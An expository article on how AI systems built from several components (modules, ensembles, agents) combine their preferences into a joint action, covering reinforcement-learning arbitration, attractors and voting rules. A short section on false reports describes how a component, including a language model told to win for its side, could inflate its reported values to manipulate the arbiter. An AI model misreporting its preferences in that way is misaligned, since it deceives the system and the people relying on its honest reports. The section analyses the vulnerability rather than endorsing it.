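# How AI components with their own objectives choose a joint action

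## Components, joint actions and objectives

Many artificial systems choose what to do by combining the preferences of several parts. A delivery robot may contain one module that scores routes by travel time and another that scores them by danger to pedestrians. A company may ask several language models the same question and return a single answer to the customer. In a warehouse or on a software project, separate agents may work side by side, each taking its own actions. All of these systems need a way to turn separate preferences into one course of action, and researchers in robotics, machine learning, economics and game theory have proposed many.

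A *component* is any part of a system that has preferences over actions, such as a module inside a robot, a model in an ensemble, or an agent in a team. To have preferences, a component needs only some way of scoring or ranking the options, and a table of numbers is enough. The *joint action* is what the system does as a whole. It can be one action taken on behalf of all the components, or the combination of their individual actions. Some systems have an *arbiter*, which is a procedure or module that turns the components' preferences into an action.

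A component's *own objective* is the reward or utility it is trained or instructed to maximise. The *system objective* is the measure by which the designer judges the joint action. A speed module can maximise its own objective and still contribute to a bad delivery. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* draws the same distinction, between each agent's private utility function and a "world utility" for the joint move of all agents. The paper treats the private functions as something the designer can set, so a designer can also choose a component's own objective badly.

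### Origins in animal behaviour and economics

Biologists and robot builders call this problem action selection. Tyrrell (1993), in *Computational Mechanisms for Action Selection*, begins with a zebra that is short of food and water while a predator lurks nearby. The zebra could graze, walk to the water hole, or stand still to avoid detection. In Tyrrell's scheme, each need is a sub-problem with its own system, but the animal can carry out only one action at a time. Without some arbitration, incompatible actions would start together and send chaotic commands to the muscles.

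Arbitration can work without a central chooser. Maes (1989), in *How to Do the Right Thing*, described an agent as a collection of competence modules that activate and inhibit one another, with the choice of action emerging from these interactions. Whether animals have a dedicated selector is partly an open question. Prescott, Bryson and Seth (2007), in *Modelling natural action selection*, list the properties a brain structure would need to count as one, and the list is close to a specification for an arbiter: inputs about the animal's body and surroundings, a way to compute the urgency of each available action, a way to resolve conflicts by relative urgency, and outputs that allow the winning action and block the others. They report a growing consensus that the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the vertebrate brain, fit this description, but they allow that an animal might change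 from one pattern of behaviour to another without any identifiable internal switch.

The economist Marschak (1955), in *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, wanted a scientific theory of organisations and started with a simple kind, which he called a team. As Radner (2018) defines it in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, the members of a team have common interests and beliefs but control different decisions, and may base them on different information. For instance, two sales offices of one airline both want a full plane with no overbooking, but each knows only its own bookings. Team theory covers which decision rules are best given who knows and controls what, and how to divide the knowledge and control among the members.

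A modern system of AI components can have both conflicting objectives, like the zebra, and many decision-makers, like Marschak's team. Each of the two traditions deals with only one of these complications, because the zebra has a single body and the members of Marschak's team share a single interest.

### Three arrangements

In the first arrangement, several modules control one body. Humphrys observes in *Multi-Module Reinforcement Learning* that their tasks run in parallel, interrupt each other, and are typically never more than partially satisfied. Designs differ in how much information the modules pass to the arbiter. In a design by Lin that Humphrys describes, each sub-agent suggests one action, and a controlling learner learns from experience which sub-agent to follow in which situation. *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) instead has every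 sub-agent report a value for every possible action, and the arbiter picks the action with the largest sum. This lets the arbiter find an action that is every module's close second choice, which it could not do if each module reported only its top choice.

In the second arrangement, several models produce one output. Each component could do the whole job alone, and its preferences usually take the form of a probability distribution. For example, one language model gives the next word "yes" a probability of 0.7, another gives it 0.2, and the arbiter has to pool the two. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) makes these preferences precise by defining a component's utility for an outcome as the logarithm of the probability the component assigns to it. We can then ask whether a component is better off under the pooled distribution than under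 its own.

In the third arrangement, several agents each control their own action, and there may be no arbiter. The joint action is the combination of their individual actions, and it may be one that no component would have chosen. For example, two robots that meet in a corridor and step aside towards the same wall block each other, although neither robot's objective favours blocking. A designer can avoid this by letting one controller choose every agent's action, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Five robots with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, notes that this growth limits central control, which also assumes fast, free and perfect communication. The most common methods train the agents together, with access to all the information, and then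 let each agent act on what it can observe.

### Why components disagree

Components may have different goals. A speed module and a safety module can have the same information about a route and still rank it differently. More data cannot resolve this difference. Somebody has to decide how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth and build that tradeoff into the system objective.

Components with the same goal may have different information. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; first appeared in 2000) gives the example of two robots pushing a box together, each with access only to its own sensors. If only one senses an obstacle, they will favour different pushes. Communicating would help, but it takes time that the robots could spend pushing, so it may be better for them to communicate only occasionally. The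 planner must then decide what each robot should do between communications.

Finally, components with the same goal and the same information may produce different estimates. Learning systems start from arbitrary numbers and correct them with experience, so two copies with different experience will score the same action differently. Averaging their scores is sensible because independent errors tend to cancel. But averaging a speed score with a safety score amounts to a judgement about what matters, since neither score is an error.

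Real disagreements between components often have several causes, which the scores alone do not reveal. A component could give a route a low score because it has a different goal, a sensor reading that the other components lack, or a badly trained estimate. Many problems with arbitration rules come from applying a remedy for one cause to a disagreement with another cause.

### Rewards, action values and equilibrium

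Most of the mechanisms for combining preferences use the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards. A *state* is the true condition of the world at one moment. When the system takes an action, it receives a *reward* and the world moves to a new state. A *policy* is a rule that says which action to take given what the system has observed. Because actions have delayed effects, the system is judged by its total reward over time, usually with each reward multiplied by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now counts as 10 × 0.9³, or 7.29.

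The *action value*, or Q-value, of an action is the total discounted reward that a component expects if the system takes that action now and follows some given policy afterwards. The last clause matters when several components share control: an action value always contains an assumption about who will be choosing later, and how. A standard way to learn these values is Q-learning, which after every step applies the correction

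Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ].

Here s and a are the current state and action, r is the reward, s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and α is a small learning rate. Suppose the current estimate is 4, the reward is 1, the best value in the next state is 10, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, the error is 10 − 4 = 6, and the estimate rises by 0.1 × 6 to 4.6.

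In game theory, an *equilibrium* is a combination of choices from which no component gains by changing its own choice alone. A *Pareto improvement*, a term from economics, is a change that makes at least one component better off and none worse off. Suppose the two robots in the corridor can each keep left or keep right. If both keep left, they pass easily and get 2 each. If both keep right, they have to squeeze past a pillar and get 1 each. If they choose differently, they collide and get nothing. Both keeping left is an equilibrium. Both keeping right is worse for both robots but is also an equilibrium, because a robot that switches alone drops from 1 to 0. Switching together from right to left would be a Pareto improvement, but neither robot can bring it about alone.

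### The decentralised decision process

The standard model for agents that share a reward but not their observations is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. At each step, every agent picks an action using only its own history of actions and observations. The joint action and the current state determine the probabilities of the next state. Each agent then gets a new private observation, and the team gets one reward. The process runs for a fixed number of steps, the *horizon*, or indefinitely with a discount factor. A solution is a joint policy, made up of one policy per agent, that earns the team the most reward. The model is closely connected to the team problems studied in economics, which *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* describes as a static simplification of decentralised Markov decision problems.

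Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, use a game that is about the simplest possible example of choosing a joint action. Alice sees whether an animal is a cat or a dog. She can quit, which ends the game with a reward of 1 for the pair. She can remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal too, which reduces the reward by 5. Or she can set a light on or off, which doesn't change the reward, but then Bob sees only the light. Bob then either names the animal, for a reward of +10 if he is right and −10 if he is wrong, or quits, for a reward of 0.5.

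The players score 10 by using the light if they both know that "on" means cat, or if they both know that it means dog. But players who have never met have no reason to settle on the same code, and a guess with even odds is worth 0 on average. Removing the wall guarantees 10 − 5 = 5, so strangers should remove it. When Hayler and colleagues paired different language models, the pairs scored well below 5. In one episode, Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, used "on" for cat, and GPT-5.2, as Bob, read it as dog. They failed even though both had the same reward and instructions to play well with an unfamiliar partner.

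Finding the best joint policy is also computationally hard. Suppose two agents each have two actions and two possible observations. Over three steps, each agent can face 7 observation histories and so has 2⁷ = 128 policies, which gives 16,384 joint policies. Over five steps, there are more than four billion billion. Bernstein and colleagues proved that with two or more agents the problem is complete for the class NEXP, so no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time, and the worst cases most likely need doubly exponential time.

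The proof uses a problem in which the environment shows each of two agents one square of a huge grid, and each agent names a tile for its square. They lose a point if the two tiles break the rules for neighbouring squares, or if they name different tiles for the same square. The difficulty arises because neither agent knows which square the other has seen. To be sure of losing nothing, they must settle on a tile for every square beforehand, which means solving the entire tiling puzzle. If all agents could see the full state, most of this difficulty would disappear. Each could compute the same best joint action and carry out its own part, provided they break ties in the same way.

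Teams of language models can be described in the same way. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (Chen, Liu and Amato, 2026) treats each agent's prompt as its observation and its whole response, including any messages to other agents, as its action. The environment combines the responses into a joint action and returns one shared reward. In this formulation, the state includes a part that stays hidden with the user, and the reward does not depend directly on that part. Such a team can therefore score well on its shared reward and still miss something the user cares about.

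Every agent in a Dec-POMDP has the same reward, so the model leaves out the components' separate objectives. When each agent has its own reward, the model becomes a partially observable stochastic game. "The best joint policy" is then undefined until someone specifies how to weigh one agent's reward against another's.

### Three modules and three routes

In the simplest setting, components with conflicting objectives share one body, have the same information and make a single decision. For example, a delivery robot can take route A, B or C, and three modules each assign an action value to every route, with higher values being better.

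| Module | Route A | Route B | Route C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 20 | 1 | 6 |
| Safety | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Battery | 1 | 6 | 5 |

Route A is by far the best for Speed but the worst for Safety and Battery. Route B is the best for Safety and Battery but the worst for Speed. Route C is no module's first choice, but it comes within a point of the best for Safety and Battery. The Pareto criterion cannot select one of the three, because any switch between them makes at least one module worse off. It would only rule out an option such as a fourth route with values of 5, 4 and 4, which is worse than C for every module.

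Researchers who study action selection call an action like Route C a compromise. It may serve all the goals together best, although it is not the best for any one of them. Prescott and colleagues give the example of a predator that stalks two birds by moving between them, in case one flies off. Many people intuitively favour compromise, but in modelling work by Crabbe, which Prescott and colleagues summarise, it usually brought little benefit. Crabbe suggested that this might be true of low-level movements but less true of choices between whole behaviours, such as finding food or finding shelter. A choice of route probably lies somewhere between the two.

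The table also doesn't show whether the modules use *comparable scales*, on which one unit of value means the same for each module. Speed's 20 may reflect a very large saving of time, or it may only mean that the designer scored speed out of 20 and safety out of 10. An arbiter that adds the values may choose a different route from one that counts first choices.

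## Adding up each component's action values

Addition is the simplest way for an arbiter to combine action values. In the delivery robot's table, route A has a total of 20 + 1 + 1 = 22, route B has 13 and route C has 16. An arbiter that adds would send the robot down route A, which Safety and Battery both score lowest. The sum only makes sense if the modules use comparable scales, and other rules exist for modules that don't. Even when the scales match, the sum can favor the wrong action if the modules calculate their values under a wrong assumption about who will choose the later actions.

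### Learning under Q-decomposition

Russell and Zimdars's Q-decomposition uses an arbiter of this kind. The system's reward is the sum of the components' rewards, and each component learns from its own reward. After every step, each component updates its value for the action the arbiter took, even if it had rated another action higher.

With Q-learning, the target for component j's correction is

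rⱼ + γ max Qⱼ(s′, a′).

This is the right target if component j will choose the next action. Another standard method, Sarsa (short for state, action, reward, state, action), has the target

rⱼ + γ Qⱼ(s′, a′),

where a′ is the action that the arbiter actually takes in s′.

Suppose the delivery robot is one step away from the fork where the three routes begin. It gets no reward for that step, and the discount factor is 0.9. The arbiter will choose route A at the fork. With Sarsa, Safety's value for the step towards the fork is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. With Q-learning, it is 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, because Q-learning uses the value of a route that the robot will not take.

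The Sarsa values add up correctly. If the whole system follows a policy π, its action value is

Q(s, a) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ Σⱼ rⱼ,ₜ ] = Σⱼ E[ Σₜ γᵗ rⱼ,ₜ ] = Σⱼ Qⱼ(s, a),

where E is the average over possible futures under π and rⱼ,ₜ is component j's reward t steps from now. The middle step only changes the order of addition, but it requires every component to use the same discount factor and to evaluate the same policy. The arbiter can then improve the policy by taking the action with the largest sum, the components can evaluate the improved policy, and so on. Russell and Zimdars showed that the system reaches a globally optimal policy if the components use Sarsa, whereas separate Q-learners lead to suboptimal behaviour.

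### The illusion of control

A Q-learning component computes what it could earn if it controlled every later action. When the components disagree, they cannot all have that control, so their values rest on an illusion of control. The resulting error always goes in the same direction. For any action a, component j's value Qⱼ(a) is at most its own maximum. Adding over the components gives

Σⱼ Qⱼ(a) ≤ Σⱼ max Qⱼ.

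This holds for every action, including the one with the largest sum, so the maximum of the sum is never greater than the sum of the maxima. The two are equal only if some action is best for all components. At the robot's fork, the sum of the maxima is 20 + 6 + 6 = 32, which is 10 points higher than the best available total of 22 because no single action is best for every component.

Separate Q-learners therefore overvalue states in which they disagree, and the system may head for such a state and stay there. Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, call these states attractors. In their simplest example, a system can wait, achieve goal 1 for a reward of r₁, or achieve goal 2 for a reward of r₂. Achieving either goal ends the episode. The component for goal 1 values waiting at γr₁, since it could achieve its goal on the next step, and the component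 for goal 2 values waiting at γr₂. With both rewards equal to 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the sums are:

- wait: 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8
- achieve goal 1: 1 + 0 = 1
- achieve goal 2: 0 + 1 = 1

The system waits. On the next step it is in the same state with the same values, so it keeps waiting forever and receives no reward. The true value of waiting is at most 0.9, because the system can achieve only one of the goals.

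Waiting has the highest score whenever γ is greater than the larger reward divided by the sum of both rewards. This threshold is 0.5 for equal rewards and 0.75 for rewards of 1 and 3. Laroche and colleagues compare the situation with Buridan's ass, the donkey that dies because it cannot choose between food and water, but they point out that the cause is different. The system can get stuck without a tie, and random tie-breaking would not help because waiting scores higher than every other action.

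Attractors also occur when there is no explicit option to wait. Suppose a player on a grid stands against a wall to the south, with a fruit worth 1 two steps away in each of the other three directions. Walking into the wall leaves the player in place and scores 3γ². Moving towards one fruit takes the player away from the other two and scores γ + 2γ³. At γ = 0.9, walking into the wall scores higher, 2.43 to 2.36, so the player keeps doing it. At γ = 0.4, moving towards a fruit scores higher, 0.53 to 0.48. The two scores are again equal at γ = 0.5. An attractor can also be a group of states, in which case the system keeps moving among them without achieving any of its goals.

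A low discount factor is one way to prevent attractors. If outcomes are certain, no reward is negative and the system can undo every move, there are no attractors when the discount factor is at most 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of actions. With four directions of movement, the limit is 1/3. Attractors are also impossible if, for every component, no action is worse than losing a turn. Laroche and colleagues give the example of scheduling, where work on one task does not set back another. Navigation rarely meets this condition, because moving towards one place usually means moving away from another.

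### Three ways to evaluate the future

The method a component uses to evaluate the future is its planning method, and Laroche and colleagues compare three. *Egocentric* planning is the Q-learning approach, in which each component assumes its own best action at every later step. *Agnostic* planning assumes that all later actions are random, with equal probabilities. In *empathic* planning, each component evaluates the action that the arbiter would choose. The three methods give these totals in the example with two goals worth 1 each and a discount factor of 0.9:

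| Planning method | Assumed later actions | Total for waiting | Total for either goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egocentric | The component's own best | 1.8 | 1 |
| Agnostic | Random | 0.86 | 1 |
| Empathic | The arbiter's choice | 0.9 | 1 |

Agnostic planning avoids the attractor because all the components evaluate the same policy, so their values add up correctly. However, that policy chooses actions at random, and the system won't follow it. Choosing the action with the highest total value is better than acting at random, but it can be far from optimal where mistakes have serious consequences. For example, the system would avoid a bridge it could cross safely, because a random walker would probably fall off.

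Empathic planning is close to Sarsa, and it leads to the optimal policy if every component sees the full state. The proof takes only a few lines. Component j's values satisfy

Qⱼ(s, a) = E[ rⱼ + γ Qⱼ(s′, a*) ],

where a* is the arbiter's choice in s′. Adding over the components gives

Σⱼ Qⱼ(s, a) = E[ r + γ Σⱼ Qⱼ(s′, a*) ] = E[ r + γ max Σⱼ Qⱼ(s′, a′) ].

The last step holds because the arbiter always chooses the action with the largest sum. The result is the Bellman optimality equation for the whole system, which has exactly one solution, the optimal action values.

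The proof fails when components see only part of the state. A component that observes only the player's position and one fruit cannot work out a*, because the arbiter's choice also depends on the other fruits. It has to guess, and different components may guess different actions. The sum then no longer describes a single future, and the maximum in the last step does not appear. Convergence is also uncertain. Egocentric and agnostic planning do converge if each component's partial view contains enough information to predict its next view, but they may converge to a poor policy.

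This is a serious limitation because a large part of the appeal of splitting up a problem is that each component can observe only part of the state. If every component must observe everything, each has to learn over the same huge set of states as a single learner would.

Adding also changes what a component's value means. Once learning has settled, the value is the reward that the component will collect under the arbiter's policy, not the most it could collect if it were in control. *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi and Tavakoli, 2022) concludes that, in a wide class of algorithms where all components learn from the arbiter's choice, the separate values have no meaning until the system combines them. That conclusion is too strong for plain addition. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues use such values to explain decisions, for instance by showing which types of reward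 favour one action over another. They note that many earlier algorithms produced inconsistent component values, and they use a variant of Q-learning that provably converges to an optimal policy.

### Pac-Boy and Ms. Pac-Man

Laroche and colleagues tested the planning methods on Pac-Boy, a maze game with 76 positions and four directions of movement. At the start of each game, every position except the player's has a 50% chance of containing a fruit worth 1 point. Two ghosts move at random, and touching one loses the player 10 points. The game has about 10²⁸ states. They used one component for each fruit position, with only 76 states to learn, and one for each ghost, with 76² = 5,776. A perfect player would average 37.5 points, and a random one scores about −80.

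With egocentric planning and a discount factor of 0.9, the player went straight to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. It scored barely better than a simple single learner. Egocentric planning with a discount factor of 0.4 and empathic planning with 0.9 were both near-optimal, although the components had only partial views. Of the two, the egocentric player learned slightly faster and finished games about 20 turns sooner. Agnostic planning did fairly well but rarely collected all the fruit, because the ghost components' values reflected the danger a random walker faces near a ghost.

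The low discount factor worked partly because going to the nearest fruit is a good strategy in this game. But it also shrinks distant rewards. At 0.4, a reward five steps away keeps only 1% of its value, compared with 59% at 0.9. When Laroche and colleagues added random noise to every component's reward, the egocentric player could no longer detect distant fruit. Empathic planning did better even with noise that had 100 times the variance.

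Egocentric planning is wrong in theory, but many researchers used it, partly because its values are easy to learn. In another experiment, on a 5 × 5 grid, Laroche and colleagues trained neural networks on 1,000 examples of correct values. With so few examples, networks that learned the egocentric values played better than networks that learned the optimal values for the whole task, even though the optimal values would have produced much better play if learned exactly. Learning a separate value for each fruit made training faster still.

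*Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated the same tradeoff on a larger scale. Its architecture gives each part of the reward its own output, or head, on a shared network and then adds the heads. On a fruit-collecting task, the architecture learned much better than a deep Q-network, a standard single learner, that used an identical network. The agnostic target worked best for the architecture on this task. Removing irrelevant inputs from each head improved the architecture's performance further, but the same change made the single learner worse.

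For the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man, van Seijen and colleagues gave every pellet, fruit and ghost its own component and used agnostic planning. Their system scored 25,304 points from the standard start, compared with 15,693 for a human player and 6,673 for the best earlier method. From random starting points it scored 23,770, compared with 15,375 for a human. Its advantages included being given the positions of all the objects and a hand-made division of the reward. When the experimenters gave a conventional learner the object positions, its score hardly changed, so better inputs alone do not explain the result. The system later reached the game's maximum of 999,990 points, but only with a component that memorised successful sequences of actions and replayed them, which worked because the game always started in the same way.

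An early version of the system reached about 10,000 points and then got worse with more training. Each pellet was worth 10 points, and contact with a ghost subtracted 1,000. As the ghost components learned, their values dominated the sum whenever only a few pellets remained, and the player stopped finishing levels. The experimenters solved this by rescaling the total from the point-scoring components to lie between 0 and 1 and cutting the ghost penalty to 10. The rescaled sum no longer estimated the game score, but it produced better play.

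### One learner or several

These results don't show whether separate learners are useful when each one receives the full input. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, using a simulated animal that had to keep four internal levels, such as food and water, near a set point of 5. The levels fell slowly, and each resource was concentrated in a different part of a grid. One agent was a single deep Q-network that learned from one combined reward. The other had a network for each need and added the networks' action values. Both agents had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters, and all the networks received the full input.

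The modular agent stabilised its levels sooner than the single learner. The single learner improved when it explored for longer at the start by taking random actions, whereas the modular agent did as well as the best single learners with almost no such exploration. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that the components explore for one another. When the need for water sends the agent across the grid, the food component learns about places its own values would not have led it to. Halfway through training, the experimenters fixed one internal level at 20, a value the agents had never encountered. The single learner lost control of the other three levels and did not clearly recover, while the modular agent kept them stable.

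The two agents differed in their rewards as well as in their number of learners. Each learner's reward was the reduction in its "drive", a measure of distance from the set points. The single learner's drive was the square root of the sum of the fourth powers of all four shortfalls, while each module's drive was the square of its own shortfall. If the animal is 3 units short of food and eats one unit, the food module's reward is 9 − 4 = 5, whatever the animal's other needs. The single learner's reward is 5 if all its other needs are met, but only about 1.9 if it is also 4 units short of water. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) describes this kind of competition between needs as a feature of real animal behaviour. The modules' rewards therefore do not add up to the single learner's reward, and some of the modular agent's advantage may come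 from having simpler rewards.

The discount factor matters here too. Dulberg and colleagues used 0.5 for both agents because it was the best setting for the single learner. Their modules were separate Q-learners, so with a discount factor closer to 1 they could have run into attractors. A follow-up, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), covered a variety of environments and found that modular agents also coped better with a growing number of conflicting needs.

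### Modular learning in 2025 and 2026

Some recent systems still combine components' preferences when choosing an action. *Modular Reinforcement Learning For Cooperative Swarms* (2026) gives each robot a separate learner for each group of sensors, and a fixed procedure, the "council", merges their recommendations. All the learners receive the same reward for the merged action, so they have different sensor inputs but the same objective. *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) belongs to a line of research that uses separate learners for positive and negative rewards. It criticises existing methods for training the two largely independently, with little interaction beyond combining their values.

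Several robotics groups instead do the addition during training. Their robots have a single policy, which chooses all the actions, and several *critics*, value estimators that help train the policy by each predicting one type of future reward. After an action, each critic computes an *advantage*, which is how much better things went than it had predicted. The training algorithm adds up the advantages and makes actions with a high total more likely. *Multi-critic Learning for Whole-body End-effector Twist Tracking* (2025) has critics for walking, moving the arm and the timing of foot contacts. Foot contacts have their own critic because their rewards are much rarer. *Contact-Guided Exploration for Non-Prehensile Locomanipulation with Multi-Critic RL* (2026), on robots that move objects without grasping them, separates rewards for the task, exploration and well-behaved movements.

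This arrangement avoids the illusion of control because all the critics evaluate the same policy, the one that will choose the later actions. Someone still has to decide how much each objective matters. The 2025 system normalises the advantages before adding them, so that no group dominates just because its numbers are large. *PUMA* (2026), a parkour controller for four-legged robots, uses a weighted sum with weights that its designers have to choose.

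*Locally-Guided Actor-Critic* (Serris, Doncieux and Sigaud, 2026) applies the same principle to reaching distant goals. During training, a planner supplies a series of intermediate goals. The critic estimates a separate value for each of them under the policy heading for the final goal, and training increases the sum of these values. The sum is exact because every value refers to the same policy. After training, the policy needs only the final goal, not the planner.

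Serris and colleagues compared four methods in five simulated environments, using the same planner and basic learning algorithm for each, and their own method had the best average performance. The most informative comparison is with a method that also rewarded intermediate goals but combined all the rewards into one signal. It did well in every environment except AntMaze. Separate values therefore seem to have helped, but most of the benefit may have come from rewarding intermediate goals.

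The evidence is weaker on whether a humanoid robot should have separate critics for walking and arm movements. *Critic Architecture Matters* (2026) compares this design with a single critic for both, on a simulated humanoid. The version with separate critics had a higher rate of validated reaches, 65.2% against 53.8%. But each version had only one training run, and the two runs also differed in their update rule, training curriculum, finger control and reward weights. The paper acknowledges that it cannot attribute the improvement to the critics, and describes an experiment that would test their effect by changing only the critic.

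## Voting and other rules for values that cannot be compared

Adding the modules' values requires comparable scales, which designers often cannot provide. Two programmers may write a speed module and a safety module separately, each choosing their own reward scale, and some objectives have no natural common unit. Other rules need less information: some use only each module's ranking of the actions, some rescale or multiply the values, and some let a single module decide.

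### Five rules for three routes

In the delivery robot's table, Speed gives routes A, B and C values of 20, 1 and 6, while Safety and Battery both give them 1, 6 and 5. Five rules lead to three different choices:

| Rule | Scores | Choice | Choice with Speed's values at a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | A 22, B 13, C 16 | A | B |
| Most first choices | A 1, B 2, C 0 | B | B |
| Largest sum of variance-normalised values | A −1.41, B 0.86, C 0.55 | B | B |
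| Largest product | A 20, B 36, C 150 | C | C |
| Obey the module with most to lose | Speed 19, Safety 5, Battery 5 | A | B |

Variance normalisation subtracts a module's average from each of its values, then divides by the module's standard deviation, which measures how widely the values spread. Speed's average is 9 and its standard deviation is 8.04, so its value for route A becomes (20 − 9) / 8.04 = 1.37. Safety's and Battery's values for route A both become −1.39. All the modules now have the same spread, so Speed's large numbers no longer outweigh the two modules that prefer B.

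The product, called the *Nash product*, comes from the bargaining theory that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. It multiplies together what each party gains over its *disagreement point*, the value it gets if the parties reach no agreement. In the table, that point is zero for every module. Dividing Speed's values by ten divides all three products by ten, so their order stays the same. Route C wins because it is the only route without a very low factor, which would greatly reduce the whole product.

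The product depends on where each module's zero lies. Adding 20 to all of Speed's values doesn't change the differences between routes, and the sum still selects A. But the products become 40, 756 and 650, so the product rule now selects B instead of C. Negative values are a worse problem, since two modules that each score a route at −5 give it a product of +25. A designer who uses this rule has to decide what value each module gets if there is no agreement, for example its value for leaving the robot in the depot.

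### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Insensitivity to units is one of several properties that a designer might want in an arbiter. Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006), in *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*, proved that no arbiter can have all of the following five when there are three or more actions. Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, list them:

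- *Universality*: the arbiter can handle any set of modules.
- *Unanimity*: if every module prefers the same action, the arbiter selects it.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the modules' preferences about a third action make no difference to how the arbiter ranks two others.
- *Scale invariance*: multiplying one module's values by a positive number does not change the choice.
- *Non-dictatorship*: no module gets its way every time.

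The proof treats the modules as voters and relies on a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Arrow studied rules that take a ranking of the options from each person and produce one overall ranking. Majority voting can fail to produce such a ranking. Suppose three voters rank three options, from best to worst, as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority's preferences form a cycle and no option is best.

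Arrow showed that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options meets all of these conditions (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Arrow's Theorem*, 2014): it accepts every possible combination of rankings; it always produces an overall ranking without circles; it ranks one option above another whenever everyone does; it compares two options using only people's preferences between those two; and it has no dictator, a person whose strict preferences the overall ranking always follows.

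A robot can still choose a sensible route under the theorem, but a rule that works well for some combinations of rankings must break a condition for others. The theorem covers only rules that use rankings. Numerical values contain more information, but the economist Amartya Sen found that the impossibility remains unless they are also comparable between people. This is why scale invariance appears on the list for modules. An arbiter that receives numbers but has to ignore their units cannot use them to weigh a large loss for one module against a small gain for another.

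The Nash product is not a counterexample, because it lacks universality. It works only for modules whose values all lie above a meaningful zero. In Sen's setting, each person's zero is as arbitrary as the unit, so the order of the products is arbitrary too. The Nash product does have the other properties: it is scale-invariant, it respects unanimity, it has no dictator, and it compares two routes without reference to a third. Among the other rules in the table, the sum lacks scale invariance, and counting first choices lacks independence.

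A designer who knows something about the modules' preferences can also give up universality with fewer drawbacks. Suppose the robot's modules are choosing a driving speed. Each has a favourite speed and ranks other speeds lower the further they are from it. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that with an odd number of such voters, the majority's preferences never form a circle and the winner is the median voter's favourite. If the favourites are 5, 12 and 20 kilometres an hour, the robot drives at 12. The three routes happen to fit this pattern too, with C between A and B. The median favourite is B rather than the middle route, C, because two of the three modules favour B.

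Modules can also grade the actions in a shared vocabulary, such as "good", "acceptable" and "terrible", with the system selecting the action that has the highest median grade. With an odd number of modules, this method meets all of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades. But the modules must apply the grades in the same way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if their thresholds for "good" can differ widely, the grades contain no more information than rankings, and an impossibility result similar to Arrow's applies. A shared vocabulary is therefore a weaker form of comparable scales.

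### False reports

Simpkins and Isbell also describe independence as the property that stops a module from influencing the choice by misreporting its preferences. Preventing that is a separate matter, because independence concerns what happens to the result when true preferences change, not whether a component can gain by misreporting preferences that have stayed the same.

The Borda count, a voting rule, can violate independence and can let a module gain by misreporting its preferences. With four options, each module gives 4 points to its first choice, 3 to its second, 2 to its third and 1 to its last. Suppose one module ranks four routes ABCD and two others rank them BACD. Route A gets 4 + 3 + 3 = 10 points, and B wins with 3 + 4 + 4 = 11. If the first module changes its ranking to ACDB, B drops to 9 points and A wins with 10, although every module still ranks A and B in the same order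 as before. If the first module's preferences really did change, the result violates independence without any misreporting. If they did not, the module has obtained its favourite outcome with a false report.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s, covers voting rules that accept any rankings, always select exactly one winner, and let at least three different options win in some circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* states that, unless such a rule is a dictatorship, a voter can in some situations get a winner it prefers by submitting a false ranking. Gibbard also proved a more general version that covers numerical reports, so sending action values instead of rankings does not prevent this. If the delivery robot's arbiter adds values, Safety can report 30 for route B instead of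 its true value of 6. B's total then becomes 1 + 30 + 6 = 37, and B beats A.

How much this matters depends on the components. Borda is said to have replied to such objections that his scheme was meant for honest people. A robot's designer can often get honest reports by reading the action values directly from modules that learned them only to predict reward. Such modules cannot adjust a report based on how it affects the arbiter, but a component that learns how to vote by trial and error can, and so can a language model instructed to get the best result for its side.

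For some voting rules, finding the best false ranking is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case efficiently. This offers little protection against manipulation when there are only three modules and a few actions. The median rule for driving speeds is more reliable. If Safety's favourite is 5 kilometres an hour and it reports 0, the median is still 12. Payments that reward truthful reports are another remedy, but they require a common currency.

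### Harsanyi's argument for weighted sums

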